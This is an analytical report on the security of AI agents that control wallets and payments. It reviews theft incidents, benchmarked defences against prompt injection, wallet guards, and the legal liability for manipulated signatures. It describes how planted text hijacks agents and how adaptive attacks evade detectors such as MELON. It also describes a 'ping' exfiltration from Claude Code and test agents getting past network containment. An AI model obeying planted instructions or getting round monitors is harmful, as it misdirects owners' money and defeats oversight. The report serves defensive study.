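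On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its users' wallets and promised to reimburse all lost funds. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reproduces the post. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* puts the losses at $150,000. A figure of $440,000 has also circulated, but that is what three addresses linked to the attacker held, and some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

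Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had probably manipulated the AI agent and exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, as in the theft two weeks earlier. His view deserves weight, but he gave it while Bankr was still investigating, and the earlier theft had made that explanation the obvious one.

TodayOnChain reports that Bankr told users to create new seed phrases (the lists of words from which a wallet derives its keys) and to check their devices for malware. This advice at least partly suggests another explanation, that someone had stolen keys. If someone had instead talked the agent into making transfers, new keys would achieve little, because that person could do it again. But a company that did not yet know the cause might give the same advice to be safe, so the advice doesn't settle the question either.

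The blockchain doesn't show whether a thief signed the transfers with a stolen key or the agent's wallet signed them after a misleading message, because the transfers would look the same either way. Bankr's logs could settle the question by showing whether an order came before each transfer. Without them, the incident is a theft from an AI agent's users, but nobody has established that the thief manipulated the agent.

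### An overpayment with no attacker

An agent can also give away its owner's money without being attacked. In February 2026 a man on X asked Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own wallet on the Solana blockchain, for a small sum. The agent sent him tokens that press reports valued at hundreds of thousands of dollars, though a quick sale would have brought in far less. According to the developer, the agent had lost track of what its wallet held and got the amount wrong.

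The stranger's message still caused the payment, because the agent would not otherwise have made one. If the developer was content for the agent to give small gifts to people who asked, then a small gift was legitimate and within the stranger's effective authorization. The agent's error accounts for the rest of the payment. The loss is the same size whether or not the stranger's story was true. On the blockchain, though, the transfer looks like a successful attack, and without the developer's explanation outsiders might have recorded it as one.

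### Human signers and a false screen

The largest theft in which signers were misled about what they were signing involved no AI agent. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea. Bybit kept the funds in a wallet that required signatures from several people, who signed through a web interface made by a company called Safe. The thieves broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the interface's code. When Bybit's staff made what looked like a routine transfer, their screens showed the details they expected, but the data they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet. The thieves then emptied the wallet.

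Every signature was genuine, but the signers believed something false about what they were approving because they were reading text written by a third party, like the workshop's agent when a fraudster emails it. Requiring several signers did not help because they all looked at the same altered interface, just as three analyst agents came to agree with the one false report they had all read.

The Bybit loss was about 8,000 times the size of the Grok transfer, so the agent cases don't prove that people are safer signers. But the Bybit attack took more effort, because the thieves had to break into a supplier and write code to deceive one particular customer. Grok's attacker, as far as anyone knows, needed only a gift and a post.

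The Bybit theft is also far better documented than any published case of an agent's loss. Investigators examined the signers' computers and recovered the altered code, so their explanation doesn't depend on guesses about what the thieves did.

### What nobody reports

| Case | Did it happen? | Did someone lose money? | Did false or planted material cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages asking agents to pay | Yes; security companies examined the live pages | Nobody has shown a loss | Only in a sandbox |
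| Grok and Bankrbot | Yes; public ledger | Yes, though most reportedly came back | Probably, but the original message is gone |
| Fourteen Bankr wallets | Yes; Bankr's own statement | Yes, about $150,000 by one report | Unknown |
| Lobstar Wilde | Yes; public ledger | Yes | The developer blames an error |
| Bybit | Yes; public ledger | Yes, about $1.5 billion | Yes; forensic evidence |

The two Bankr cases are a tiny part of cryptocurrency crime. Fortune (2026) counts 207 attacks in the six months to August 2026, including one on owners of Coldcard devices, which generated recovery phrases in a flawed way that let thieves guess them. TodayOnChain cites the data service DefiLlama for industry losses of more than $800 million in 2026 by the time of the Bankr breach. Losses from the Grok transfer and the 14 wallets come to roughly $335,000 before any recovery, or about 0.04 per cent of that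 total. This share is a poor measure of how risky agents are, because they probably also control a tiny part of the money. Calculating a loss rate would require the number of agents with wallets and the amounts they hold, and nobody has published reliable figures for either.

Public reports also leave out failed attempts. Bankr has not said how many people had tried to get tokens out of Grok's wallet before one succeeded. If the first person to try succeeded, the system was very easy to exploit. If thousands had failed, it was much more secure than the headlines suggest, though still not secure enough for a wallet that holds $180,000.

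Other losses may never be reported. A developer whose agent spends $3 on a fake licence may not notice the charge. If the workshop's agent pays a fraudster's address, the owner's books will show the invoice as paid until the merchant complains, and she may then report ordinary invoice fraud without mentioning that an agent read the invoice. A customer whose agent picked a worse product because of a badge has no incident to report.

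Cryptocurrency cases are also overrepresented in the public record because anyone can inspect a blockchain. A bank could quietly fix an assistant that misled customers, and the public knows about the flaw at bunq only because the testers and the bank chose to publicise it. Zscaler, Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the pages they describe, which gives them a reason to classify a prank as an attack. Google sells AI agents and has the opposite incentive, but Khodayari and colleagues also found mostly disruption and defence, which supports Google's conclusion that most planted text is crude or harmless.

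The cause of a loss is the hardest detail to establish. After the Bybit theft, investigators could examine the computers on which people had approved the transaction. For an agent, the equivalent evidence is the full context the model received just before it called the wallet, along with a record of who wrote each part. If the operator doesn't keep that record, neither the operator nor the owner who wants her money back can tell whether the agent was persuaded, the software failed or someone stole a key.

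## Tests of defences between reading and signing

The owner may never find out why her agent signed a bad payment, so she has good reason to stop such payments beforehand. A defence can act in the model as it reads, in the software that passes data between the model and its tools, in the wallet just before it signs, or on the screen where the owner approves. Most published tests use planted instructions, because researchers can easily check whether an agent carried one out. The workshop also faces emails that falsely claim the timber merchant has changed wallets, which are much harder to defend against.

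### Training, detectors and auditors

In CrAIBench, retraining taught a small model to resist most planted memories without adding software to the agent. Other defences leave the model unchanged and look for signs that planted text is steering it.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector based on the observation that a hijacked agent does much the same thing whatever its owner asked for. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the detector runs the model again on the same retrieved text, but replaces the owner's request with a neutral one to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it. The detector keeps a list of the tool calls from these second runs and stops the agent if a call in the real run closely resembles one on the list.

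If the invoice email tells any assistant that reads it to send the wallet's whole balance to some address, an agent that obeys will call the payment tool in both runs, and the match raises the alarm. With a harmless web page, the second run only writes a summary, so there is nothing to match.

Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on AgentDojo, the framework underneath CrAIBench. With GPT-4o and the most effective of four attack wordings, 321 of 629 attacks succeeded without a defence and six with MELON. The agent also completed 66 of 97 ordinary tasks with MELON, down from 78, and the second run roughly doubled the cost of model calls. The detector raised a false alarm in nine ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside document, such as a to-do list on a website. The researchers reasonably count these as real risks rather than errors,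 but the users still didn't get what they asked for.

Across the three models, 66 attacks with one of the wordings got past the detector. In 48 of them, the planted text worked through what the agent told the user, for example by persuading her to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. Invoices would pose a different problem, because an invoice is itself a request for payment. The detector will stop both honest and forged invoices if the second run treats them as instructions, and let both through if it doesn't.

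The paper's full title calls the defence provable. The proof concerns a version with n second runs, each using a different neutral request, in which the detector averages the resemblance scores. If an attack scores μ on average and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of missing it is at most exp(−2n(μ − θ)²). With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 runs, that is about 0.03 per cent. The formula assumes that μ stays above θ and that the runs err independently. Independence is doubtful when the same model reads the same text 100 times, and an attacker who knows how the detector works will try to write a text that lowers μ.

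*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a second model between the agent and its tools. This auditor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a condensed record of earlier steps and the proposed tool call, but none of the raw text the agent retrieved. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves a goal the user set, and whether the details match the people and limits they named. If a call fails a check, the agent receives the reason and tries once more.

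On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the auditor cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 45.14 to 0.69 per cent. Ordinary tasks took about 1.4 times as long with the auditor. The agent completed 85 per cent of them with or without it, but every completion rate in the paper's AgentDojo results is a multiple of 2.5 per cent. That suggests a test of about 40 tasks, which could easily miss a drop of a few percentage points.

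In the published procedure, the agent's second attempt goes to the tool without another audit. This did little harm with texts written without the auditor in mind, but an attacker who knew the procedure could target the second attempt. Ying and colleagues ran one small test of attacks on the defence itself, such as text telling it to skip its security check, and none succeeded. But the auditor never reads retrieved text, so those attacks had little chance of reaching it.

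The same isolation can keep the auditor from detecting a false address. The workshop's owner named the merchant but gave no address, so unless the record of earlier steps includes the address from August, the auditor has nothing to compare the new one with.

### Attackers who adapt

People had written most of the attacks in both studies before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks developed against each one. The basic method was to write candidate texts, try them on the defended system, score the results, and repeat with new texts based on the best ones. In some tests a language model did the rewriting, and in others a program used the defended model's internal values to calculate which words to change. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences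 by hand.

| Defence | What it does | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text with special symbols | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | 2% | 96% |
| MELON, with Llama 3.3 70B | Compares the real run with a second run | 1.3% on average | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

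The 1.3 per cent figure comes from Zhu and colleagues, and the other figures come from Nasr and colleagues. Three of the four detectors that scan text for attacks also failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent.

Against MELON, the search found texts that happened to trigger the harmful call only in the real run. When the search program had a full description of the defence, it wrote texts that requested the harmful action but included an instruction for any system that was only summarising to ignore the request. The second run then produced no matching call, which is how an attacker lowers μ.

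The workshop's owner can't treat these percentages as the chance that the next fraudulent email will succeed, because they come from attackers who could keep trying, with plenty of computing power. In the tests of scanning detectors, the search also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster who emails one workshop sees only whether the money arrives. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how much effort it took. Still, a criminal can practise on his own copy of a public detector, so the success rates of the adapted attacks are a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve than the original near-zero rates.

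Adding more detectors helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can search for a single text that all of them miss. If three detectors each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, but the misses are not independent when an attacker searches this way. The researchers found that combining detectors did not stop their attacks, though they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attempts.

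MetaSecAlign's result is also a reason for caution about the retrained model in CrAIBench, which learned from a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept generating new attacks during the training. AgentVisor was not among the 12 defences, and until someone attacks it in the same way, its 0.69 per cent reflects only its performance against familiar wordings.

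### Labels on data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data according to who could have written it, carries the label along as the data moves, and applies fixed rules to the labels before any sensitive action, so it does not depend on recognising an attack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES's main rule allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted.

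There is no reliable way to trace how much each input influenced a model's output, so the output takes the strictest label of any input. Under this rule, an ordinary agent can't pay once it has opened a stranger's email. The design rule that David C relays has the same drawback. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. A second model with no tools can read the contents and extract what the planning model needs.

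The payment to the timber merchant would go like this:

1. The owner's request comes from her, so it is trusted, and so is the planner's context.
2. The planner searches the mailbox. A mail server can authenticate the sender's domain, but anyone could have written the body, so FIDES puts the body in a variable.
3. The planner asks the second model to extract the amount and the address. Both go into new variables and stay untrusted.
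4. The planner calls the payment tool, with those variables as the amount and the recipient.
5. The policy engine, which is ordinary code, checks the labels. The decision to pay is trusted, because no untrusted text reached the planner. The recipient is not.

Whether the payment goes through depends on the rule. For messages, Costa and colleagues suggest a rule that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted content. The same rule for payments would refuse this one, whether the invoice was genuine or forged. If the rule covered only the decision to pay, the fraudster would get the money even though the planner had read nothing he wrote.

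The owner can get round the refusal by typing the address herself or having the agent choose from a list she keeps. But payment details usually reach a business on the invoice, and a small firm with a new supplier may have no other source for them. A system can make a controlled exception, which researchers call endorsement, and treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for one purpose, but somebody still has to decide which addresses to endorse.

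FIDES can also restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may then let that answer influence an action. The answer is too short to carry an instruction, but it can still be false. If the planner asks whether the merchant has changed wallets, the fraudster's email can lead the second model to answer yes.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, also uses ordinary code to control what a model's plan may do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes CaMeL as an interpreter that enforces policies while executing plans written by a model. A plan can contain the step "pay the address on the invoice", so CaMeL's designers also have to decide when to trust an address on an invoice.

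Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. An unprotected agent running on GPT-4o followed 152 planted instructions. With FIDES's rules switched on, the agent followed none, but the set-up partly explains that result. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could come from. They also didn't count attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions, such as one that produced a misleading summary.

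The rules cost a lot of function. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

In the paper's headline result, FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower on average than that of the agent without rules. Better models narrow this gap somewhat, since with OpenAI's o1 the lead over the basic agent rose to 16 per cent.

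Many of the failed banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocked these tasks by design. The researchers also say their policies did not check the details of tool calls, so a rule requiring a trusted recipient might have blocked still more.

Labels chosen in this way can miss fields that an attacker controls. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed the password because a transaction's amount was large, without reading the description, which was untrusted. Amounts counted as trusted because no attack in the benchmark used that field. But anyone who sends a customer money chooses the amount, as the sender of the two-cent transfer to the bunq customer did.

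### Caps, payee lists and simulation

*Proof-Gated Signing* compares several checks that a wallet can use to refuse a transaction without knowing why the agent proposed it. The tests used 260 scripted transactions, 140 harmful and 120 honest, in a simulated blockchain economy. A transaction counted as harmful if, with no defence, it moved more than a dollar to accounts that an attacker controlled or that nobody could recover, or gave away a vault that the wallet owned.

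| Check | Harmful transactions stopped | Honest transactions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved payees and contracts | 100 of 140 | 100 of 120 |
| Simulation with a limit on losses | 81 of 140 | 117 of 120 |
| The paper's full guard | 131 of 140 | 117 of 120 |

The allowlist blocked every transaction that sent money to the wrong place, including payments to addresses that resembled a real payee's. It also blocked 20 legitimate transactions, half of them because they used an exchange that wasn't on the list.

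All 40 of its misses involved what the paper calls state drift, in which something on the blockchain changes after the check and before the transaction runs. In one version, the wallet pays a listed payee in a token whose owner can charge a fee on transfers. The fee is zero during the check, but the owner then raises it to between 30 and 90 per cent, and the payee receives the remainder. Simulation missed all 50 drift attacks, because it shows only what the transaction would do at the time of the check.

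The full guard runs the simulation, works out the least favourable result that the owner's policy allows, and attaches conditions to the transaction, such as a minimum amount the payee must receive. If a condition fails when the transaction runs, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. None of the drift attacks made money against this guard. The conditions typically added about a sixth of a second and, at the prices the paper assumes for Ethereum, between 10 cents and 3 dollars in fees.

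The nine harmful transactions that got through came from an attack in which the agent makes 20 to 30 trades on a dishonest exchange and loses about 1.8 per cent on each, which is within the limit for a single trade. Only a cap on total losses stops this. With a cap of $5,000 per session, the attacker took at most $4,760, compared with up to $10,800 without it. The cap also counts ordinary trading fees, so it blocked nine of 200 honest transactions in a trial.

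One independent researcher wrote both the guard and the attacks used in these tests. The paper acknowledges this and describes its percentages as results for these kinds of attacks, not a forecast. An independent audit of its first draft found that the guard had credited payees with money they never received. The guard doesn't cover permits, such as the one for the coffee subscription, because the owner signs them outside the transaction.

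The paper's 20 episodes with live models suggest how the layers might work together. Twelve of them contained planted material, and in eight of those the model did not act on it. In two, by its own report, the smaller Claude model tried to obey, and a safety filter in the software running it blocked the tool calls. In the remaining two, the models proposed the deposit to the fake bridge, and both the guard and the list of approved payees blocked it.

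The guard refused because money would leave the wallet with nothing measurable coming back, not because it detected that the bridge was fake. Real bridges work that way too, so an owner who uses them would have to list the ones she trusts, and the protection would then depend on the accuracy of her list.

*Proof-Gated Signing* also tested a strong Claude model as the reviewer. On half of the scripted scenarios, it stopped 58.3 per cent of the attacks, against 93.3 per cent for the guard. It approved all five fake-bridge deposits because they look the same as real ones. When it also received the simulation's results, it caught more fake exchanges but approved all five attacks in which an exchange's owner changed its code after the check, up from two. The simulation had run before the change, so its results described the old code. But the reviewer rejected every trade that set no minimum price,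 including five that an attacker was about to exploit and that the simulation check let through.

### What the owner sees

An owner can catch a bad payment only if her screen shows what the key will sign. Landrock and Pedersen discussed this requirement in 1998 under the name "what you see is what you sign". A wallet meets it if the screen takes every field from the data sent to the key and neither the agent nor an outsider can change the display. The signers at Bybit lost this protection when thieves altered the interface.

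For the timber payment, an exact display would correctly show $1,840 and a 42-character address, but that wouldn't help an owner who doesn't know the merchant's address by heart. The wallet could search its record of past payments and show her that she has never paid this address and that the last payment to this merchant went to a different one. This check needs no language model, and an email can't change the record, but it doesn't help with a new supplier.

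Costa and colleagues also warn that frequent requests for approval lead to confirmation fatigue, where owners get tired of checking. If the workshop's owner reviews 40 payments a month and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, she will see a fraudulent one about every two years, after roughly a thousand honest ones. Asking her only about new payees and unusual amounts would make each request more informative, but the rule for choosing which payments to ask about can miss fraudulent ones.

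*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a gap in the approval checks of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before "ping", a command that tests a network connection. Before "ping" contacts a computer, it looks up the computer's name. Instructions hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and put them into the name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server.

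Approval protects the owner least when the person who gains from it also supplies the reason for it. Suppose a fraudster convinces the agent that the timber merchant has moved to a new wallet, and the agent asks the owner to confirm. She then reads the fraudster's claim in her own assistant's words. In the camera purchase, the merchant's terms similarly gave an innocent reason for a higher limit. A well-designed wallet would keep such explanations off the approval screen or name their author. The owner can also ring the merchant on a number from an old invoice, because a fraudster who controls only the email cannot answer that phone.

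### Strict rules or better models

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A reference monitor, which is ordinary code outside the model, should check every sensitive action against an explicit policy. A better model may reduce the number of attacks that reach the monitor, but security should not depend on the model.

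The paper gives two reasons not to rely on the model alone. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that decides what its owner authorized will sometimes decide wrongly. The model's behaviour can also change between runs, or when an attacker rewords a message. Both objections apply to AgentVisor and the Claude reviewer too, because they use another model for the check. With a written policy, people can see why something was refused, and removing a permission can't accidentally allow anything new, as long as the code that enforces the policy works.

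As evidence, the paper examines 11 real attacks on AI products and concludes that secure information flow would have been relevant to all of them. The researchers chose the attacks themselves. Most of the attacks leaked data or ran commands and none diverted a payment, so the analysis doesn't show how well the principles would protect a wallet.

One argument for better models is that rules can stop an agent from doing useful work. FIDES completed about half of the banking tasks under its rules, and an owner whose agent can't pay bills may switch the rules off. Models have also improved, and Claude Opus 5 rarely obeyed planted instructions in Gray Swan's benchmark. A capable model may also notice something odd that no one thought to write a rule for, as the reviewer did with the trades that had no minimum price.

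The paper accepts that defences in the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model cost money and reduce functionality. It leaves open the hardest part of its own proposal, which is translating the owner's wishes from ordinary language into the precise policy the monitor needs. If a model does this, the monitor will enforce any errors in the translation.

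Capable agents may also find ways round the rules. The paper discusses how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared service for installing software, which made outside requests for them. The paper treats this as a failure to check every path, not as proof that containment can't work. For the workshop's wallet, this means the agent must have no indirect way to edit the payee list either, such as through a spreadsheet that the wallet imports each night.

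For payments, the evidence favours rules wherever the owner can state one in advance. A payee list and a spending cap are easy to set up, and they protect just as well when an attacker finds better wording. Better models matter more for choices that rules can't settle, such as which supplier to use.

### Plausible lies

Neither approach solves the problem of false data that looks ordinary. The table shows how the main defences would handle two such cases. In one, an email falsely claims the timber merchant has a new address. In the other, the real merchant's invoice is $100 too high by mistake. None of these studies tested either case, so the entries are based on how each defence works.

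| Defence | False new address | Invoice $100 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for planted instructions | Probably no alarm | Probably no alarm |
| Rule that the recipient must be trusted | Refuses | Allows |
| Payee list | Refuses | Allows |
| Spending cap of $2,000 | Allows | Allows |
| Simulation | Allows | Allows |
| Exact display | The owner has to know the address | The owner has to remember the price |

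The rules in the first column refuse the payment whether or not the claim is true, so they also block an honest payment when the merchant really has moved. The owner must then change the list. A fraudster also wants her to change it, and can try to fool her instead of the agent.

If the owner approved an order before the invoice came, code can catch the overcharge by comparing the two amounts, because the merchant's invoice can't change the order. Labels don't help with a wrong oak price from a feed that the owner chose, because they mark the feed's data as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about authentication, which "establishes origin rather than safety or correctness". A maximum price in the order, as in AP2, protects her better than any check on the feed.

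A better model might notice that the new address differs from the one in the agent's notes from August, and ask about it. But a first invoice from a new supplier has no earlier address to compare against, so a better model has no more evidence than a simpler one.

So the remaining protection comes from a source that the liar doesn't control, such as a phone call to the merchant, or a small test payment that the merchant confirms over the phone. This takes little effort for a workshop whose suppliers change their details once every few years. An agent that buys from new sellers every day would need a call for each one, and its owner will probably stop making the calls.

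## Who answers in law for a signature obtained by manipulation

If the workshop's owner skips the phone call and her agent pays the fraudster, she may ask her wallet company for the money back, and it may reply that her own agent signed the payment with her key. No court appears to have decided whose act a signature is when an outsider has tricked a language-model agent into making it, so lawyers have to argue from general rules about contracts and payments, and from cases about simpler software and deceived people.

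### The person behind the software

Courts and legislators have mostly held people responsible for the software they use. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded damages to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The US federal E-Sign Act allows software to form a contract if its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but does not specify when an action is attributable.

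The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in 2024 for states to enact, offers an answer (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, for example by accepting a marketplace's terms. Without such a procedure, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

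UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law attributes a system's action to the person with the strongest link to it. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not know about each step the system takes. The workshop's owner deployed the agent, set its limits and wanted the timber, so an order it placed would almost certainly be attributed to her, even if a stranger's email had prompted it.

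The person whose agent placed the order might still not have to pay for it. UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability, and leaves mistake, fraud and any claim against the agent's supplier to each country's other laws. Similarly, under Article 6, a court can't refuse to recognise an order solely because the system relied on changing data, such as a price feed, but it can refuse for another reason, such as fraud.

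The Model Law has no force until a state enacts it, and none appears to have done so. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) published on 1 September covers 11 model laws, the latest from 2022, but not this one. It also omits some older model laws, so this one's absence is not conclusive. The Parliament of Mauritius' *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems". UNCITRAL used that phrase in its 2005 convention on electronic contracts, while the Model Law uses "automated system", so Mauritius may have drawn on the older text.

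### What the other side knew

Under Article 8 of the Model Law, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. According to the guide, the article covers interference by third parties, so it should apply to planted text. However, states can enact the rest of the Model Law without Article 8, and the parties can agree to exclude it.

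Suppose a planted email leads the workshop's agent to order 40 pallets of oak. A seller who sent the email can't enforce the order, because he knows the owner didn't expect it. An honest seller is in a stronger position. If the workshop had never ordered more than one pallet, he perhaps ought to have asked about an order for 40, but an order for two would raise no suspicion and the owner would have to pay.

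The leading case on mistakes in contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it failed to update some of its systems, which stopped receiving prices from other exchanges. Its software then closed out several customers' positions by buying ether at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. The seller was a trading program run by B2C2, whose programmer had built in that price as a fallback for when market data was unavailable. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

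Quoine argued that the customers' mistake made the contracts void or voidable. Four of the five judges disagreed. They assessed B2C2's knowledge by what its programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades happened, and found that he had not set the price to exploit anyone's mistake. They also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw the trades would have recognised an obvious error.

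The majority's reasoning suits a program that does only what its programmer wrote. The trial judge had noted that the law might develop differently for artificial intelligence. The people who built the workshop's agent never thought about oak, and the price it accepts depends partly on what strangers write, so the builders' state of mind reveals little about what the owner intended. Her instructions would be a better guide. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the design and operation of her system, but left the matter to judges.

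Nobody lied in *Quoine*, either. A buyer who relied on a seller's false statement can often undo the contract even if she understood every term, so the case wouldn't prevent a claim against a merchant that deceived an agent. It is more useful to an honest merchant who receives an order that a stranger manipulated the agent into placing. The agent's owner is then mistaken about the reason for the order, and the merchant has done nothing to exploit that mistake.

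A dishonest merchant might argue that it lied only to a machine. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a system that responds without human intervention, but it is a criminal law. Civil courts would have to decide whether an owner relies on a statement that only her agent read. They would probably find that she does, since otherwise merchants could lie freely to any customer who uses an agent.

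### Payments the customer did not want

Regulation E covers electronic payments from US consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person is no longer authorized. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives access to a relative or co-worker is therefore fully liable even if that person exceeds the authority given.

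She may therefore lose the protection by giving an agent access to her account. If the agent is her tool, she initiated the payment herself. If the law treats the company that runs the agent as a person she gave access to, the exclusion applies. She could argue that the fraudster initiated the payment through the agent, and that she never gave him access. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, said in 2021 that a transfer is unauthorized when a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing her login details and then uses them. A bank would reply that someone who only emailed the agent never had login details. No court appears to have ruled on this.

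The consumer has an easier case if a thief steals the agent's key and signs for himself, because she never gave him access. The bank might then bear a loss that would have been hers if the thief had persuaded the agent to sign. As with the 14 Bankr wallets, the payment record may not show whether the thief stole the key or persuaded the agent.

Regulation E would not help the workshop, because it covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Its application to digital dollars is also unsettled. In January 2025 the Bureau proposed interpreting the rule to cover some stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal in May. Even if the rule applied, an owner who holds her own keys would have no bank to ask.

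The workshop would also still owe the timber merchant $1,840, because paying a stranger does not normally discharge a debt. In *Arrow Truck Sales v Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a buyer sent about $570,000 to a fraudster who had emailed false payment details. A federal court in Florida ruled that the buyer had to bear the loss, because the buyer had received conflicting details and could have checked them by phone. A court might reason the same way about an agent that had August's address in its notes.

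Under the EU's payment services directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. For most online payments, the payer's bank must check her identity with at least two factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and generate a code that is valid only for a specific amount and payee. This stops an agent from changing the payee after she approves the payment, but not from showing her a fraudster's account beforehand.

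The rule fits poorly with purchases made in her absence, because nobody is there to use the fingerprint. Payment firms can rely on exemptions, such as those for small payments and for payees on a list she has confirmed, or a merchant can collect the payment under an earlier approval. She can then claim a refund from a merchant-collected payment within eight weeks if her approval did not state an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. Under the directive, a record that a payment instrument was used is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment.

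English judges have distinguished a deceived customer from a disloyal agent. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a customer to transfer £700,000 abroad. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to question her instruction, because she had authorised the payment herself. But a bank must make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's agent, such as a company director, is trying to defraud the customer. An AI agent that follows planted text is not trying to defraud anyone, so neither rule clearly fits. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses deceived into making domestic bank transfers, but the regulator designed that requirement for cases where a person is deceived.

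### Terms set by payment firms and AI providers

Between businesses, the contract will often determine who pays. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at 12 months of fees, subject to exceptions. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $100 a month could recover at most about $1,200 from the provider, even if its agent sent a fraudster $50,000.

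In 2025, Visa and Mastercard launched programmes that let an agent make purchases with its own payment token instead of the card number. The token lets the card issuer recognise the agent and apply limits. It is also evidence that the cardholder gave the agent access, which could weaken a later claim that a payment was unauthorised.

Standard terms for automated contracts are at an early stage. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft written for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved it. In 2025, the institute adopted separate model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

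### The $80 camera

In the camera demonstration, the user wanted to spend at most $50, but the merchant's false terms led the agent to sign for $80. Aviv and colleagues treat a closed mandate signed with the agent's key as the user's authorization only if it satisfies the limits in her open mandate. If her open mandate had set a $50 maximum, a payment company that released $80 would have made a mistake, and she would have a strong claim against it. But she had approved an $80 ceiling, so the payment companies checked correctly and she has to seek a remedy from someone else.

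| Who might bear the loss | Ground | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | It made a false statement that led to the sale | She must prove what the agent read; the signed record shows that she agreed to $80 |
| User | She approved the ceiling, and the agent's act counts as hers | The screen described the ceiling misleadingly |
| Agent provider | Its update loosened the rule that should have raised an alarm | Its terms may cap or exclude liability |
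| Payment company | It released more than the signed maximum | No breach if the signed maximum was $80 |
| Model developer | Its model accepted the merchant's terms | It usually has no contract with her, and fault is hard to show |

Regulation E would probably not help her, because she benefited from the transfer by receiving a camera. An EU customer could try claiming the refund for unexpectedly large charges, but the spending limit shown on her screen counts against her. Returning the camera would be a better option, since EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

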